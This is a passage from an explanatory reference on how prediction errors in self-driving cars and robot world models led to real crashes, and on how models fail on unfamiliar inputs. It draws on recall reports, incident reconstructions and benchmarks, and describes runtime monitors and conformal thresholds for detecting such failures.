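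Uber's software discarded old information that it needed, while Cruise's relied on old information when newer evidence contradicted it. Tracking software has to balance the two. In a common method, it predicts a quantity such as speed from past data and then corrects the prediction with a new measurement $y$:

$$\hat x = \hat x^{-} + K\,(y - \hat x^{-})$$

Here $\hat x^{-}$ is the prediction, $\hat x$ is the corrected estimate and $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the measurement. Suppose the software predicts that a bus is travelling at 8 metres per second, but the sensors measure 3. If $K$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 7.5 and the car is unlikely to brake much. If $K$ is 0.9, the estimate is 3.5. A high weight also makes the car react more to noise in the sensor data, so raising $K$ does not fully solve the problem. Cruise has not published its method, and the formula only illustrates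 the trade-off.

The faulty code had been in use since January 12. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision and concluded that the error would not recur.

Later that year, an oddly towed pickup misled two Waymo cars within minutes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck driving straight along a central turning lane in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. It was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

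Waymo attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the persistent mismatch between the directions the two vehicles pointed. It doesn't say what path the software predicted. The software may have expected the pickup to go roughly where its wheels or body pointed. If a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second and the software gets its direction wrong by 15 degrees, the predicted position is 2.6 metres too far to one side after one second, which could make a blocked lane look clear.

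Both collisions happened at low relative speeds. Nobody was hurt, neither car had a passenger, and the damage was minor, according to Waymo (2024). The company began sending out a software fix on December 20, 2023, and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024.

Waymo calls such combinations of vehicles exceptionally rare, which is plausible. But rarity protects a fleet less than it seems to, because several cars that share a flaw can encounter the same unusual combination.

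### When the software expects too much danger

An empty robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, hit a car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, after its software wrongly predicted what the car would do. The car was edging out of a driveway towards the road. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" in this situation that the other car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and then plan a path based on that. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the car instead stopped in the shoulder lane, and that the robotaxi braked hard before the collision. Nobody was injured.

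It may seem odd that expecting another car to pull out would cause a collision, but a planner can respond to that forecast by steering behind the car, through the space it is about to leave. With the penalties from the earlier cyclist example, the planner would do this if the model gave a 99% chance that the other car would drive on, but would slow down if the model gave 90%. Both forecasts favour the same outcome, but only the overconfident one leads to a crash when the other car stops. (These numbers are invented, and Zoox has not said which way its robotaxi planned to go.)

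Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles that day. Two days later it concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving in areas where the vehicles stayed below that speed. By April 17 it had installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles.

A year earlier, in April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test vehicles with safety drivers after the vehicles braked when they didn't need to, according to Zoox. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the vehicle from behind. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcycle was weaving through traffic behind the other vehicle when the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into it. Claims Journal reports that the motorcyclists were injured.

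Zoox told NHTSA that the severity was low and the situations were unlikely, so neither problem was a safety defect. NHTSA disagreed, and Zoox filed a recall report in March 2025, after it had updated the software.

Uber therefore had some reason to fear false alarms, but a fixed delay was a poor solution because it also postpones braking for real hazards. When Uber later removed the delay, it reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

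### The Cruise dragging accident: a wrong picture of the present

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The software's worst error was misjudging what had just happened, not mispredicting what would happen next. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives the most detailed public reconstruction, based on an investigation that Cruise commissioned from its lawyers and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

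The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up by 8 mph because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She walked on into the Nissan's lane. Koopman argues that the robotaxi was still wrong to speed up, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

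Traffic from the other direction then blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could have led to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The simple planning formula given earlier also leaves out collisions between other road users, because it penalizes only those involving the self-driving car. A driver who saw a person standing in front of a moving car in the next lane might well have slowed down.

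The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Within a second of the first impact, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably. She entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. This seems right, but the margin is small. Braking from 18.4 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 4.8 metres, and the remaining distance allows for a delay of only a fifth of a second. The software commanded braking half a second after she entered the lane, when it detected something in the road that it did not recognise as the same pedestrian. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

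Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after many types of collision and to stay where they were after others. In its *Equipment Recall Report* of November 2, 2023, Cruise acknowledged that the software mistook this for a side collision and chose to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle moves to when it cannot continue safely. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the robotaxi drove forward and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph.

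A Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian stopped only because her body was holding back a wheel, which began to spin, and the software treated the spin as a vehicle fault. The robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

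A better forecaster could have helped before the impact, for example by predicting the collision between the woman and the Nissan. It would have made no difference to the dragging, because the car's error about the person it had just hit came before any prediction, as with the hidden obstacle at the beginning of this reference.

Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It developed an update that it claims would have kept the car still. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* recommends a more general remedy, making the car wait for a remote operator's approval before it moves after hitting a pedestrian. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, so even a short wait might have prevented much of the harm.

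Cruise's handling of the accident is another reason for some caution about recall reports. California suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, the company's lawyers found that managers knew about the dragging by the morning after the accident but did not point it out when they briefed officials. The managers had intended to let a video show it, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

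Zoox reported a related weakness in its own vehicles in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A vehicle that is stationary or barely moving might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. If a collision put the person there, Zoox says a separate system gives some protection by detecting the impact and alerting remote staff. This protection doesn't depend on the vehicle still tracking the person.

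### Santa Monica: a collision that braking made milder

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's statement in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the software detected the child immediately and braked hard, cutting the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries and walked to the pavement.

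In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo cites an estimate from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick reaction cut the impact energy by more than four fifths compared with that driver. The injury curve in the previous section puts an adult's risk of serious injury at about 9% at 14 mph and 3% at 6 mph, but its data include no children.

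Waymo's comparison takes the approach speed as given. NHTSA (2026), which has opened an investigation, notes that this was school drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly. Since braking distance depends on the square of speed, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped completely from

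$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

By this estimate, driving a little over 1 mph slower would have been enough to avoid contact, though Waymo's speeds are approximate.

Fast detection seems to have contributed more to the milder outcome than forecasting did. Waymo does not claim that its software predicted a child behind the SUV. A planner that allowed for that possibility could have slowed the vehicle before the child came into view.

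### Robots and newer world models

All of these accidents involved road vehicles. None of the records links an injury by a robot arm, a humanoid or a warehouse robot to a learned world model, but this is weak evidence that such injuries don't happen. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and recall reports must describe the defect, so the public sometimes learns what a car predicted. If the only recorded fact is that a robot arm struck a worker, readers can't tell whether the cause was a prediction, a sensor or a badly placed fence. For robots, the best evidence on wrong predictions still comes from experiments, such as those with the missed cup rims and the falsely predicted successes described earlier.

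None of the road accidents is traced to a video world model or a world action model either. The cars used trajectory forecasters, and it is unclear whether all of these were learned. Koopman reports that Cruise's forecast of the pedestrian came from machine learning, while the NTSB describes Uber's predictions as based on goals assigned to each class of object. The recall reports for the bus, the towed pickup and the driveway don't specify how the predictions were made.

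Prediction errors in newer models should still reach the brakes and steering in much the same way. A latent-state model can still lose track of a person, even though it has no "bicycle" label that could change wrongly. A video model that has seen few pickups towed backwards may continue their motion in the wrong direction. A planner given a probability of 99% instead of the correct 90% will make the same bad choice whichever kind of model supplied the number.

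These accidents cannot show how often newer models would make such errors. A model that learns directly from video might be less likely to repeat Uber's mistake, because programmers do not specify which goals a bicycle can have. But it might also fail in ways that forecasters do not.

Investigators may find those failures harder to explain. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a tenth of a second because Uber's software separately recorded how it classified the woman and what path it predicted for her. A log from a world action model that turns camera images into movements might contain the images, the movements and thousands of internal numbers. An investigator could see that the robot moved towards a person but might be unable to tell whether the model had stopped detecting the person, predicted their movement incorrectly or failed to act on a correct prediction.

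### Why similar errors ended so differently

| Accident | Error | Speed | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Lost the pedestrian's past movements and did not expect her to cross | 39 mph at impact | Pedestrian killed | Keep history, allow for crossing anywhere, brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable |
| Cruise, San Francisco, March 2023 | Assumed that the hidden front of a bus was still moving | About 10 mph at impact | Moderate damage, no injuries | Software update after two days |
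| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Took a run-over pedestrian for a side collision | 18.6 mph at impact, then up to 7.7 mph | Pedestrian severely injured | Stay still after such a collision |
| Waymo, Phoenix, December 2023 (two cars) | Mispredicted the motion of a towed pickup | Low relative speeds | Minor damage, no injuries | Software update from nine days later |
| Zoox, Las Vegas and San Francisco, April 2024 | Braked unnecessarily hard | Not published | Motorcyclists injured | Interim restrictions, then software updates |
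| Zoox, Las Vegas, April 2025 | Too confident that a car would pull out | Driving above 40 mph; impact speed not published | Collision with a car, no injuries | Avoid roads above 40 mph, then a software update |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | No forecasting error established | 17 mph, cut to under 6 mph at impact | Child slightly injured | None announced at the time; NHTSA investigating |

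The errors with the bus and the towed pickup resemble the one in Tempe, since in each case the software misjudged the motion of something its sensors had detected. Much of the difference in outcome comes from the direction of travel. A car that runs into a vehicle moving the same way hits it only at the difference between their speeds. If the vehicle in front brakes at $a$ and the car behind keeps its speed for another $t$ seconds, the difference is $a\,t$. For a bus that brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared and a car that reacts two seconds late, that is 4 metres per second, or 9 mph. A pedestrian crossing the road is not moving away from the car, so the same delay can mean an impact at the car's full speed.

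A car's bodywork also protects the people inside, though several of these robotaxis were empty, while the pedestrians had no such protection. However, impact speed alone would overstate the difference in severity between the two pedestrian accidents. The Cruise robotaxi hit the woman with less than a quarter of the Uber car's energy per kilogram, but it then ran over her and dragged her. Its behaviour after the collision mattered at least as much as its impact speed.

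In Tempe, the remaining protections all failed. The operator was looking away, Volvo's emergency braking was off, and Uber's software delayed braking and then did not apply the brakes fully. In the Cruise bus collision, the car braked, but late. The Santa Monica robotaxi apparently did not predict the situation, but it braked as soon as it detected the child and so could reduce the harm.

Waymo and Zoox both cited the low severity of their collisions in discussions with NHTSA. The severity was low partly because of what the vehicles hit. If the software had misjudged a person walking beside the tow truck the same way it misjudged the pickup, the car might have hit that person at full speed.

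## What the models do with inputs unlike their training data

Waymo described the backwards pickup in Phoenix as exceptionally rare, so a forecaster that learned from recorded traffic would probably have seen few scenes like it. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike those in the model's training data. A robot or car will meet such inputs sooner or later, because no set of recordings covers every street, object and surface. They can differ from the training data in several ways:

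- *Appearance:* the scene behaves as usual but looks different, because of fog, low sun or a camera that someone has moved.
- *Hidden physics:* the scene looks as usual but behaves differently. A carton may be full instead of empty, or a floor may be slippery.
- *Objects and behaviour:* the scene contains something the recordings hardly ever show, such as a pickup travelling backwards.
- *Body:* the machine itself has changed, for example by getting a longer arm or differently placed cameras.
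- *Actions:* the planner considers a movement that nobody demonstrated.

Hidden physical properties, such as weight, differ from the other cases because they may not show in an image. A photograph of a full carton can be identical to one of an empty carton, so the model can be badly wrong about a picture just like those it was trained on.

Several of these changes can happen together. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a car that engineers have validated under certain weather and sensing conditions and that must notice when those conditions no longer hold. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers can't work out from that alone how much this car's risk rises when fog starts to hide pedestrians from its camera.

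### Why the prediction still looks confident

A neural network is a formula that turns any input of the right size into an output. Training adjusts the formula until its outputs fit the training data, but hardly constrains them anywhere else. Suppose a simple forecaster estimates the probability that a person will wait at the kerb from their distance to it, $d$, in metres:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(d-1)}}$$

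Everyone in the training data was on foot and within two metres of the kerb. For someone 1.5 metres away the formula gives 88%, which may be about right. For a man on an electric scooter three metres away it gives 99.97%, because it extends the trend from closer pedestrians. Large networks don't always become more confident as inputs become stranger, but ordinary training doesn't make them less confident either.

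A model that also predicts its own margin of error has the same weakness. Training typically minimises the average of

$$\log \sigma(x) + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma(x)^2}$$

over the recordings, where $\mu(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the predicted spread and $y$ is what really happened. On familiar inputs, a $\sigma$ that is too small makes the second term large, so training corrects it. If no recording shows an icy road, nothing in the average penalises a small $\sigma$ on ice. The spread therefore reflects how much outcomes varied in the recordings, and not how few recordings there were.

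The machine can also reach unfamiliar situations through its own actions. Planner exploitation, described earlier, is one cause, but small errors can also lead there without any search. If each step carries a 1% chance that an error takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The model predicts less accurately there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

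During a rollout, a model's own predictions can become inputs unlike its training data. According to *Orbis* (2025), earlier driving world models do well on straight roads, but their predicted frames blur during longer turns. The models can't recover from the blurred frames, and the imagined car stops too early. In one example, the car in a rollout by the model Vista stops within ten seconds.

### Moving the camera

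V-JEPA 2-AC takes its actions as movements along fixed axes, but it isn't given the camera's position, so it has to infer from the image which direction on screen corresponds to which axis. Often the robot's base is outside the frame, and the image doesn't contain enough information to determine this. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well for all their experiments.

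They also measured the problem by placing the camera at various angles around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees, where 0 is at the robot's base and 90 is to its left. At each position the arm made 200 random horizontal movements of roughly 5 centimetres. The team then calculated which action the model would have chosen to get from the frame before each movement to the frame after it. That action differed from the real movement by about 1.6 centimetres on average. Much of the error was a rotation, as if someone had turned the model's axes, and the angle of rotation changed almost linearly with the camera's position.

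A little geometry shows why the robot could still reach its goals. If the arm aims straight at a goal but its movement comes out turned by an angle $\theta$, the fraction of the distance left over is

$$2 \sin(\theta/2)$$

If the arm moves 20 degrees off course, 35% of the distance remains, so a 5-centimetre movement ends 1.7 centimetres from its target. The robot then takes a new picture and aims again, leaving 12% of the original distance after two movements and 4% after three. With a 60-degree error, the arm would circle the goal without getting any closer. In the reaching tests, the arm always came within 4 centimetres of the goal, though by a less direct route than necessary. But if someone's hand is beside the path, the first crooked movement may hit it before the robot can correct its aim.

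Assran and colleagues suggest a calibration they did not use in their experiments. The robot would make some random movements, compare them with the model's inferred actions, and rotate later actions to match. This should reduce the error but probably would not remove it all, because their best-fitting correction stretches movements about 1.5 times as much in one direction as in another, which a rotation can't do.

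### A familiar task in a changed scene

*LIBERO-VPro* covers many more visual changes. It tested three world action models and three vision-language-action models, all trained on the same clean simulated demonstrations. The tests covered 40 tasks under 96 settings, with ten trials per case, for a total of about 196,000 simulated episodes. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the changes.

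| Condition | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM | Vision-language-action models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 92.5–97.2 |
| Target object hidden in the images | 93.4 | 84.7 | 93.4 | 81.0–93.4 |
| Target has an altered shape | 88.2 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 79.3–85.4 |
| Container closed or object in another pose | 43.6 | 45.5 | 41.4 | 37.1–45.5 |
| One camera's images out of date | 17.0 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 20.5–27.0 |
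| One camera view missing | 10.1 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 22.7–29.3 |
| Another object in the target's usual place | 4.8 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 22.3 at most |

The robots did well when the target was invisible but badly when another object stood in its usual place. Both results make sense if the models have largely learned where the target normally is. The arm then reaches for that place whether or not the target is visible, and picks up whatever is there. The contact records support this explanation, since the gripper touched only the wrong object much more often when that object stood in the target's usual place. High success with a hidden target is therefore not good evidence of robust vision. This behavior is also worrying in a robot near people, because a hand might be resting where the cup usually stands.

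The models also performed poorly when the scene required different actions, such as opening a closed drawer before putting something inside. Success rates stayed between 71% and 95% when the researchers made the images ambiguous without changing the physical scene, so the main difficulty seems to be changing the plan rather than interpreting the images.

When a camera view was missing, every world action model did worse than every vision-language-action model, so learning to predict the future gave no visible protection in this test. But in Zhou and colleagues' matched comparison, described earlier, access to the predicted future clearly raised success under changed conditions. That comparison is the fairer test of what prediction contributes, because the six models here differ in many other ways.

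The researchers repeated four of the changes on a real Franka arm with LaWAM and one of the vision-language-action models, using ten trials for each combination. The two models succeeded in 80% and 100% of normal trials. Blacking out the outside camera, or putting another object in the target's place, cut these rates to between 0% and 10%. Delaying the outside camera's images by one planning cycle had more varied effects. The vision-language-action model's success rate fell to 20% on a pick-and-place task but stayed at 100% on a shorter task.

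### Identical pictures, different physics

A robot pushes a free-standing wall of mass $m$ and thickness $b$ at height $h$. The wall slides if the force exceeds $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the floor and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It tips over if the force times $h$ exceeds $mgb/2$. As the robot pushes harder, tipping therefore comes first if

$$h > \frac{b}{2\mu}$$

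For a wall 10 centimetres thick, the critical height is 10 centimetres if $\mu$ is 0.5 and 20 centimetres if it is 0.25. A push at 15 centimetres tips the wall in the first case and slides it in the second, but the two cases could look the same in a photograph. The wall's mass doesn't affect whether it tips or slides, but it determines how hard the robot has to push.

*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ambiguity limits any model that learns only by predicting what it will see. More video of walls that nobody pushes can't reveal the friction under them. To demonstrate this, the team built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but differ in density, friction, contact height or the thickness of a liquid, and tried three quite different models on them.

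Researchers showed GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, pictures of a ball at the top of a ramp and asked it to predict what would happen. They repeated each prompt five times. When the prompt gave little context, some answers predicted that the ball would miss its target. When the prompt described the release and the collision, the answers usually named the right physical effects but often predicted the wrong outcome. In one scene, the ball hit a wall of jelly below the wall's centre of mass and the wall toppled forward, but many answers predicted that it would only bend or slide.

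Given the opening frames of two scenes to continue, the video model LTX-2 produced collisions without proper contact and water that moved inconsistently. V-JEPA 2-AC planned pushes against a wall, and a physics simulator carried them out. For a high push, the plan gave roughly the right motion but not the right result. When the wall was changed to concrete, the plan didn't adapt reliably, which is unsurprising because the planning objective compares images and doesn't include force or friction.

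These tests are better as illustrations than as measurements. Thorpe and colleagues report few success rates, and V-JEPA 2-AC learned from footage of real robots, so the simulated scenes may have differed from its training data in appearance as well as physics. Some of the GPT-5.5 answers counted as failures were statements that a cup might tip. That is a reasonable answer if the picture and prompt don't determine the outcome, and it is more useful to a cautious planner than a confident guess. The underlying argument is stronger than the tests because the wall calculation doesn't depend on any particular model.

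Thorpe and colleagues accept that a robot can often find the hidden quantity by acting, for instance by giving a light trial push. They propose building a separate model for each question from the few quantities that matter, such as friction for pushing or viscosity for pouring. They call the software that would choose those quantities automatically "the central open problem".

### Rare hazards on the road

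Recorded drives seldom include someone suddenly appearing in front of the car. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) therefore inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into thousands of real camera scenes, changing only the pixels covered by the object and its shadow. The object was placed where the car's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The study compared each model's plan for the edited scene with its plan for the original.

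The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. A car at a steady speed $v$ that brakes immediately at $a$ can stop within $\tau$ seconds' worth of road if

$$v < 2a\tau$$

With $a$ at 8 metres per second squared and one second of warning, the limit is 58 km/h, so all of these cars could have stopped. But seeing the object rarely led to a safe plan. The table shows how many percentage points seeing it with two seconds of warning added to the share of plans that avoided an at-fault collision and stayed on the drivable surface.

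| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM (world action model) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (world action model) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |

The poor result for crossing pedestrians arises partly because both world action models and ReCogDrive receive only one camera frame, which can't show that someone is walking. But one frame can show a person standing in the lane, so this limit doesn't excuse a plan that drives through them. The test ran in open loop, so some models might have braked later, as new frames arrived.

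An ordinary object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so poor visibility was not the problem. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning, which often mentioned the pedestrian, but their plans mostly failed to avoid the pedestrian. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a similar gap between reasoning and planning in 1,000 recorded rare situations, including accidents, night driving and bad weather. Movements worked out from a model's written reasoning were usually better than the ones it planned.

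The likely cause is that the training data contain hardly any emergency braking. A short round of extra training on edited scenes taught ReCogDrive to brake hard, even for types of object it hadn't seen and in unedited scenes, and barely worsened its ordinary driving.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that dangerous moments in driving datasets almost always end safely, because the drivers who recorded them avoided the crash. The researchers gave two world models that predict video, Vista and GEM, dashcam images from just before real collisions, and the models often predicted that no collision would happen. This is similar to the optimism bias described earlier. The researchers also trained their own model on accident videos, with crashes making up about 40% of the clips before rebalancing. They report that it predicts imminent collisions more faithfully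 and still rarely predicts false ones.

Adding dangerous scenes to training helps some systems more than others. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), training on scenes built around each planner's weaknesses cut closed-loop collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another. Generic aggressive scenes helped the first planner but not the second, whose collision rate was 38.8%. The second planner nevertheless got its best open-loop collision score after training on the generic scenes, so its open-loop results were a poor predictor of its closed-loop driving.

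*GraphWorld* (2026) reports average collision rates of 0.16% to 0.17% for a planner with a world model under simulated snow, rain and fog, compared with 0.30% to 0.36% for a baseline. The difference is encouraging but calls for caution because the tests were open-loop, meaning that the planner's decisions did not affect what happened next. Unusual behaviour by other drivers may matter more than weather. The collision rate of *FocalAD* (2025), another planner, rose from 0.09% in ordinary scenes to 0.97% in aggressive ones, and this was the smallest relative increase among the methods compared.

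People can also craft inputs to cause errors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which altered objects or images made vision software misclassify, miss or lose track of things. Several of the experiments on object detectors used real-world data, while others ran only in driving simulators or on recorded images. A detector's mistake doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, so these results show how harm could begin more than how often it would follow. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a concern specific to world models. If a machine uses its world model to check whether an action is safe, an attack that corrupts the model's prediction can also let a dangerous action pass the check.

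### How far broad training helps

The models can still work in places where they were not trained. V-JEPA 2-AC handled new objects in two laboratories that do not appear in its robot data, with the success rates given earlier. Its predictions also captured some physics. When the team turned them back into pictures, the cup moved with the arm if the gripper was closed and stayed in place if the gripper was open.

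Assran and colleagues credit the encoder's training on more than a million hours of internet video. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2-AC on only about 23,000, yet Octo did much worse at picking things up. This fits their explanation, but the two systems also differ in design. Cosmos was trained on 20 million hours of video and did even worse at handling objects, so the amount of video alone does not determine performance. A more controlled comparison kept the encoder's design the same and increased its training set from 2 million to 22 million videos. Average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by one percentage point, a modest gain that is weak evidence about controlling a robot.

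The laboratory tests covered new rooms and objects but not a new robot body, because both laboratories used the same type of arm as in the training recordings. The team had also chosen the camera position because it worked. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a new body can greatly affect performance. The smaller DreamDojo model became far better at normal tasks after extra training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot, although that training probably also made the tasks more familiar.

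For cars, the Alpamayo models allow a rough comparison. Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 percentage points from seeing a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead on scenes with cameras and frame timing close to those in its training, but only 17.6 points on scenes with a different camera set-up. The gain did not drop in this way for stationary cars, and the two sets of scenes also differ in other ways, so the camera set-up only partly explains the difference.

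### An invented answer and an invented future

A language model asked about a nonexistent book may produce a fluent summary of its plot. The forecast for the scooter rider has a similar cause, since both models produce a plausible output for an input their training didn't cover. But a language model can also respond with "I don't know that book." If a car's world model produced no prediction, the car would keep moving, and something else would have to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on.

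A mistake by a language model or a driving model affects its later inputs. A language model that has invented a character will write its next sentence as if the character exists, but a user can delete the conversation and start again. When a car has drifted towards the kerb, the driving model has to steer it back from there.

A robot or vehicle can also correct itself by observing the results of its movements, which a language model working only from text can't do. V-JEPA 2-AC could reach its goals despite its crooked axes because each new picture showed where the arm had gone. When a language model invents a plot summary, nothing in the text reveals that the book doesn't exist. Observing the results helps only when the first wrong movement is harmless and the mistake is visible in time. A car's camera, for example, may not show that the road is icy until the car has begun to slide.

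## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting the damage

When a car starts to slide on ice, its movement no longer matches the model's prediction. A runtime monitor uses signals like this to check whether the model is still reliable while the machine is operating. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine needs a safe response, which can be harder to design than the monitor.

### Signals that a prediction may be wrong

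Engineers often detect unfamiliar inputs by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) applied this method to robot arms in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained one world model, froze it, and then trained five small networks to predict its next latent state. Each network outputs a best estimate and a spread.

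The spread helps to distinguish two reasons for being unsure. A block may slide a different distance each time, however much data the model has, or the model may never have seen such a block. Only a lack of data means that the model is out of its depth. Seo and colleagues isolate it by taking the uncertainty of the combined prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks:

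$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ out of $K$, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and centres $\Delta$ apart, the team's version of entropy gives

$$u = \ln \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}}$$

If both networks predict that a block will slide 10 centimetres, give or take 6, then $u$ is 0 because their predictions match, even though the outcome is uncertain. If one predicts 10 centimetres and the other 16, each give or take 1, then $u$ is 0.69, the maximum for two networks.

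A monitor can instead estimate how far an input lies from the training data, but its effectiveness depends on which input it checks. In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, the world model's training data contained no examples of a car entering a forbidden zone. When the team had the model predict the car driving in, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. That spot resembled the training data, so a monitor that checked only the predicted state would have raised no alarm.

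The team measured this weakness in a similar simulation whose training data contained no failures. A safety check based only on the familiarity of the predicted state classed 44% of the unsafe states as safe. Checking the state and the action together reduced this to 12%, and using disagreement between networks reduced it to 5%.

Surprise, the gap between what the model predicted and what the sensors then measured, can reveal an error whatever its cause, provided the sensors can detect it. But surprise can be measured only after the machine has moved, so it may help prevent a second wrong movement but not the first.

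Uncertainty estimates can also get worse on unfamiliar inputs, when they matter most. The previous section described a forecaster that estimates the probability that someone will wait at the kerb. Suppose a second forecaster differs only in having a 5 in the exponent instead of a 4. For a pedestrian 1.5 metres from the kerb, the two give 88% and 92%. For the man on the electric scooter three metres away, they give 99.97% and 99.995%. Their estimates are closer together for the scooter rider, although neither forecaster has any data about scooters.

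Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the input is familiar. As described earlier, networks trained on the same mislabelled data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Each of these signals is a number, so engineers have to choose a threshold for triggering an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it that comes with a guarantee. Suppose engineers have scores for 99 examples that they did not use in training, and a new example comes from the same source. If nothing sets the new example apart, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five.

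Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use this to limit missed hazards. They score how dangerous each action looks, and calibrate the threshold $\tau$ on $n$ actions that really were hazardous. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of those scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. A new hazard with score $s$ then satisfies

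$$P(s < \tau) \le \delta$$

With 99 recorded hazards and $\delta$ at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the check has at most a 5% chance of missing a new hazard.

Seo and colleagues use the same idea to limit false alarms instead. Nobody can collect a representative sample of situations that a robot has never met, so they calibrate on familiar ones. For a robot that plays Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower, they had 30 recordings of familiar situations. For each recording, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below, and they took the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold. For a new recording of familiar situations, the probability is at least 90% that at least 90% of the steps will stay below the threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar situations the monitor misses.

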